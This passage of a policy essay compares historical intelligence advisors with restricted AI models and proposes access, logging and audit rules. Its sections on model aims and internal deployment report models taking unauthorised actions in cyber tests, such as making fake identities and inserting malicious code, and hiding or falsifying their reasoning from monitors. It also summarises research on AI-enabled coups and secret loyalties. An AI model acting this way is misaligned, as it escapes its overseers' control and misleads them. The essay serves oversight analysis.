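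A buyer can test for some kinds of slant by asking a model to argue for and against the same policy, or by swapping the parties in a question, and comparing the answers. These tests would catch a model that argues for one side but refuses to argue for the other. They would miss a model that treats both parties alike but has learned to be vague about whether a bombing raid worked. To detect that vagueness, the buyer needs questions with known answers, including answers its own leaders would dislike.

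No public evidence shows that the order has changed a model's answer to an intelligence question. But the dispute over Claude suggests that officials may apply the label "woke" loosely. When Trump banned Anthropic, he called it a "radical left, woke company", although the dispute was about surveillance and weapons. A company that wants to keep its contracts might reasonably decide to avoid annoying the administration on any subject.

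### Who tests the models

The Commerce Department has a small centre that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the AP story as carried by ABC News, describes an organisation poorly equipped to resist pressure. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April a new director lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent director since.

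In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

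Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, which it needs. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI) and had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on the risks. It also said he would ensure continued American leadership.

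Neither report claims that anyone has changed a test result. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August Congress began asking why. While it published them, outside researchers could run similar tests on a public model and notice if the official result looked too favourable. They can't check unpublished results this way, and they usually can't run the tests at all on a model that only trusted partners can use.

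## What the cases share and how an AI advisor differs

Governments and companies restricted all of these advisors in similar ways, but the restrictions failed for different reasons.

| Case | Who had access | Limits on questions | Limits on answers | Main failure | How it came out | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | Mostly named posts at army level and above | Few | No forwarding; a cover story for attacks | Staffs took its silence before the Ardennes as reassurance | The German attack | Analysts advised telling staffs about gaps |
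| Magic | A few officials in Washington | Few | Only conclusions and fragments for Hawaii | Commanders at Pearl Harbor never saw the berthing message | Official inquiries | New rules on circulation |
| Bay of Pigs | Planners, Kennedy and a few senior officials | Nobody asked the Cuba analysts about the landing | Secret even from the CIA's own analysts | No independent test of the plan | Defeat, then two inquiries | Analysts commented on later operations |
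| RYAN | The KGB and the Politburo | Moscow asked only for signs of war | Reports reached monitoring staff without their sources | Officers sent what Moscow wanted | A KGB officer who spied for Britain | No known reform |
| Iraq estimate | Intelligence agencies, officials and Congress | A three-week deadline | A public version without most of the caveats | Too much confidence in weak evidence | No weapons after the invasion | Standards for analysis and an ombudsman |
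| NSA and FBI databases | Agency staff | Suspicion or specific facts before a search | Not the main control | Staff did not count some searches as searches | Government reviewers and a judge | Prior approval, audits and new default settings |
| Secret networks | Cleared staff, including technicians | Need to know, weakly enforced | A ban on disclosure but few barriers to copying | Insiders took far more than their jobs required | A chat partner, newspapers and social media | Limits on copying, discipline |
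| Claude Mythos | Approved organisations | Different permitted work at each level | Security firms' customers see only reviewed work | Outsiders got in with a contractor's credentials | A news report | Published levels of access |
| Claude in defence | Government users and contractors | No mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons | Ordinary secrecy rules | Nobody outside the department could check compliance | Court documents | Other models replaced Claude |

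### Patterns and exceptions

The breaches usually involved an insider. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all had permission to log in, and the online forum group that gained access to Mythos had help from a member who worked for a contractor. Ultra stands out because thousands of insiders kept it secret for about three decades.

Short access lists often excluded people with useful knowledge, such as the CIA's Cuba analysts and Admiral Kimmel. But access wasn't always enough. The Energy Department's specialists examined Iraq's aluminum tubes and still lost the argument, and before the Ardennes offensive, intelligence staffs explained away evidence they already had.

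Leaders rarely had to order anyone to change an answer. Moscow asked for signs of war and got them, and by early 2003 American analysts had good reason not to reopen the question of Iraq's weapons. The pressure over Venezuela was unusually explicit, but the National Intelligence Council didn't give in to it.

Organisations also tended to learn about their failures from somebody else. The NSA is a partial exception, since its own review in 2009 found more violations and it reported them. There are probably other exceptions, because problems that an agency catches early rarely become widely known.

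### Copies and records

Someone who stole a decoded message learned what one German officer had told another, while someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, can keep asking the model new questions for years without an access list or a log. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made a similar point about published weights, saying that once they are out, the developer can't revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

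A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without touching the weights, by training another model on many of its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), though critics reply that distillation is a standard part of AI development. Ultra did not carry this risk, because its readers could not have rebuilt Bletchley Park from the messages they received. Output rules for an AI advisor therefore have to limit how many answers one person can take away, as well as who may see each one.

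Record-keeping is easier with a model. Its operator can keep every question and answer with the time and the user's name, so an inquiry after a disaster could read exactly what an official asked. Historians of the Ardennes have had to rely on recollections that Neil Webster wrote forty years later.

But a log contains only what its designers decided to record, and the FBI's old filtering tool recorded nothing. People who know that every question is logged may also avoid asking awkward ones. A minister who privately doubts a war plan might tell a trusted analyst over lunch but not type the doubt into a system that a political rival could one day search.

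### What 98.5% compliance means at scale

At the FBI, 98.5% of searches for Americans followed the rules. If users asked an AI model a million questions a day and followed its rules at the same rate, they would break them 15,000 times a day.

If a reviewer needs five minutes to look into each breach, the 15,000 would take 1,250 hours, or a full working day for about 156 people, and someone would first have to find them among the million. The FBI's rate may not carry over to AI models, since software can block some bad questions before anyone sees an answer. But AI agents can also ask thousands of questions without a person reading any of them. Either way, a compliance rate that sounds excellent for a few thousand searches would, at this scale, leave more breaches than a normal audit office could handle.

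### One model's mistakes reach everyone

In 2002, specialists at the State and Energy departments disputed parts of the case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. If every agency had asked the same AI model, they might all have gotten the same wrong answer and taken their agreement as confirmation.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how little extra copies of a model add. The researchers had AI agents answer 50 forecasting questions and checked how often they were wrong on the same ones. For agents running on the same model, the errors had an average correlation of about 0.68, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent forecasters:

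N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.68, ten agents are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. When ten copies pooled their views in a simulated betting market, they were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one agent working alone (70.2%).

Buying models from several companies provides fewer independent opinions than the number of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. At a correlation of 0.78, the same formula makes three models worth about 1.2 independent ones. The paper suggests this is because the companies train on much of the same internet text and then adjust their models in similar ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity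 Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different companies choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict, and recommends measuring how models behave instead of counting suppliers.

These correlations don't show that human advisors would do better. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent advisors, and on which questions and models one includes. People also make the same mistakes as each other on hard questions. For example, even intelligence services in countries that opposed the Iraq war believed that Iraq had banned weapons. None of these studies compares models with the human analysts they would replace, which would be the fair comparison.

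### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. KGB officers in London did much the same for Moscow, but they knew they were doing it, and some complained.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of posts that readers of an online forum had judged to show the writer in the wrong.

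In one of their experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more candid one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more. In another experiment, the flattering reply had the same effect whether people believed it came from an AI or a human.

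Even a perfectly rational user can be misled this way. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, had 557 people play a game in which they saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and how sure they were, and then a chatbot gave them another example. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as even numbers rising by two. If the chatbot then offers 8, 10, 12, the example fits both the guess and the true rule, so the player learns nothing from it.

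The player may still feel much surer. Suppose only one in 50 sets of three even numbers rises by two. If the chatbot had picked its example at random, 8, 10, 12 would favour the narrower rule by 50 to 1. If it picked the example to suit the guess, the example gives no evidence for either rule, but a player who doesn't know this will still think it favours the narrower one by 50 to 1.

Only 5.9% of the players who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples. The random group also had the most dropouts, which may account for some of the gap. The ordinary version made people about as overconfident as a version instructed to confirm their guesses.

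The best evidence on the other side is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people tasks drawn from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting share prices and choosing how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who talked to it moved away from their leanings, and the choices of people with opposite leanings came 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Their accuracy also improved slightly on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the AI would push people further apart.

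This experiment is a better guide to everyday advice, because it covered many kinds of decision and compared an ordinary AI with no AI. The two studies' results probably differ because the AI had useful information about investing that participants hadn't considered, whereas in the number game it contributed only the examples it chose. A leader planning a secret operation falls somewhere in between. A model might have a lot of general information about Cuba, but its only information about the plan would come from the leader. Bissell could have described the landing to such a model just as favourably as he did to Kennedy.

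A model that remembers its users may be more sycophantic. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which an imaginary user expressed a mistaken belief. They later asked a model a related question. When GPT-5.2 could see the whole earlier conversation, it switched from the right answer to the user's mistake on 5.7% of the moral questions. When it used a popular memory tool that stores short notes on each user, it switched on 41.2%. On science questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. The notes tended to keep the user's beliefs and omit the AI's objections. Most of the effect disappeared when the user had admitted the mistake.

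*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes similar results from a study of real users, in which models often agreed more with a person when they had a profile of them or a longer history. Two officials on opposite sides of an argument could therefore consult the same model and each conclude that it supported them. A human briefer who agreed with both would be found out when the officials met.

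### Trusting the answer too much

Researchers studied over-reliance on machines in national security before chatbots became common. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. A little knowledge of AI seemed to make people overconfident in it, while those who knew more were better at judging its advice.

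Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were similar in age and education. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all analysed trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

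Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but so may familiarity with AI, since they took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials. In this task, people wrongly rejected the AI's advice much more often than they wrongly followed it.

People seem to trust an AI more when they can converse with it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for a particular answer. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow an always-right AI 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants couldn't tell which AI was helping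 them, and the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

Just having an AI available can also stop people from admitting ignorance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a later experiment, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones made people consult the AI less, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without it.

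Film trivia is very different from a decision about war, and the researchers deliberately picked questions on which the AI failed. The result about feedback is the more worrying one for secret advice. At Brest, a count of prisoners confirmed Ultra's estimate within a week, so the general learned when to trust it. Policymakers learned that the estimate on Iraq was wrong only after the invasion, and the KGB could never have proved that an attack wasn't coming. An official who asks a model about a rival's intentions may not find out for years whether it was right.

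### When the model's own aims are in doubt

Human sources have aims of their own. Curveball, for example, invented germ factories to bring down Saddam Hussein. A model might have its own aims too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests on cyber tasks. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Most of this activity came from Mythos 5.

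These incidents are a good reason not to let a model guard its own logs or choose which of its answers people check. They don't show that a model has a lasting plan, since an agent that pursues its task too aggressively might behave the same way. Testers can put the same question to a model thousands of times with small changes, which no human analyst would tolerate, but this works less well if the model can tell that it is being tested.

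### Models that stay inside the company

The most restricted advisors of 2026 may be models that only their makers can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at both companies. Both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. According to these sources, the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff have debated whether to keep future models for internal use only or to stop training new ones.

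Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed a model noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Its staff used both models heavily for coding, work by AI agents and generating data, and it had no plans to release the stronger one. The company called this a normal part of research, since it trains many experimental versions it never intends to sell.

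Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from outsiders who would misuse it, but does little to prevent misuse by insiders or harm by the model itself. Unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most serious incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

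*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties begin when a company releases a model to outsiders, so regulators may know little about one that stays in-house. The June executive order has the same gap, because a company that never gives a model to trusted partners never triggers the 30-day review.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that companies might cut back outside access to their best models to gain an advantage over competitors. A company that did this would be the only user of its strongest advisor and the only one checking how it was used. Kirkpatrick objected to much the same arrangement in the CIA's Cuba project, where the officers preparing the invasion also judged its chances of success.

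### Too few users or too many

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Someone planning a coup has always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them. Developers might also give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few officials might have sole use of a model that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking.

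The Bay of Pigs shows how much human staff get in the way of secrecy, since the people borrowed from Robert Amory told him roughly what was going on. A model that keeps its user's secrets would not have told him anything.

The opposing argument is that wide access helps attackers. In September, OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and it planned to limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If one person in a million would use such a model to cause a disaster, a billion users would include about a thousand such people, while an access list of 2,000 would probably include none.

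These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to share their best systems with several institutions, not with everybody. Giving 50 organisations access instead of one makes it much harder for any of them to have a decisive advantage, and adds few potential attackers. Then opening the model to the public adds many more potential attackers and does less to spread power, since a single citizen with access to the model can't do much to stop a coup.

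This works only if the 50 are independent. The June shutdown showed that a single government letter could take Mythos 5 away from every customer, so most of the power stayed with the government. Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that theirs is the only arrangement nobody can switch off, but that also makes it the hardest to reverse if the model turns out to be dangerous. Fixed rules on who can remove an organisation from the list, and on what grounds, would be a safer way to make access dependable. Investors and executives also want rules instead of case-by-case decisions, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

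### Rules for 50 organisations and 2,000 users

Suppose a company gives 50 organisations access to a model that is very good at hacking and planning. Each organisation has 40 users, and each of these 2,000 people asks 20 questions per working day. At the FBI's rate of compliance, 600 of the 40,000 daily questions would break a rule.

To get access, each organisation names its users and the task each one needs the model for. Permission lapses after six months unless the organisation renews it. The technicians who run the system go on the list too, but they can't read the questions or answers, because Snowden and Teixeira both got their access by maintaining networks. Five of the 50 places go to bodies that neither the company nor the White House chooses, such as auditors who work for Congress. The company publishes its criteria and gives reasons when it rejects or removes anyone, neither of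 which the White House did for its list of trusted partners in 2026.

If a renewal takes half an hour, this requires about 2,000 hours of paperwork a year. The risk of leaks also remains. Even if each user has only a 0.01% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%.

The rules for questions cover anything that makes the model produce or select information, including filters and automatic checks. Staff at the NSA and FBI didn't apply their agencies' rules to the NSA's alert list and the FBI's filter because they didn't think of them as searches. The system logs everything but requires a written reason only when a question concerns something dangerous, such as breaking into a live network or profiling a named person. If 5% of questions need a reason and each reason takes 30 seconds to write, users together spend about 17 hours a day writing them. Requiring a reason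 for every question would take 333 hours a day.

The larger problem is that people may avoid useful questions, as some FBI agents apparently did. Users can therefore ask first in an emergency and explain by the next day, much as Judge Walton allowed the NSA to do when a life was in danger. As a result, the advisor will answer some improper questions.

The system numbers each answer and records who received it, so that the company can send every recipient a correction. American agencies had no uniform way to send such corrections before the Iraq war. Users may pass a conclusion, without the full answer, to anyone who needs it to prevent serious harm. Washington could have passed conclusions to the commanders in Hawaii in this way. Users need a second person's approval to take out a large batch of answers, which would have slowed Manning down and would also hinder distillation.

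The second approval will delay some legitimate work. A conclusion given without support is also hard to judge, and French commanders disbelieved the ones they got from Ultra for about six months. A warning may reach an attacker before its intended recipients have acted on it.

To make room for dissent, two specialists write down their own view before a major decision and before they see the model's answer. A third person asks the model the question again, in a new session with no memory of the original user, and requests the best case on each side. The specialists' objections stay attached to the answer. The Bay of Pigs is the main reason for this rule, and the experiments on sycophancy and over-reliance also support it. If the three people spend two days on each decision, ten decisions a month will occupy about three full-time staff, and every specialist is one more person who could leak.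 A second company's model would be cheaper, but it would probably share too many of the first model's mistakes to replace the specialists.

Outside inspectors appointed by Congress read 200 random questions from each organisation every month, along with the questions the system rates as most risky. The surveillance court instead relied on the NSA's own description of its searches, which was mistaken. An organisation with 40 users asks about 16,000 questions in a month of 20 working days. If 2% of them break a rule, a random sample of 200 has a 98% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to 18%, so the sample would expose a common practice but miss most rare abuses.

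The inspectors also test the model on questions with known answers and examine the models that the company uses only in-house. Just reading the random samples would take about five people full-time. The inspectors would see secret questions from all 50 organisations, so a foreign intelligence service would probably try to recruit them before anyone else.
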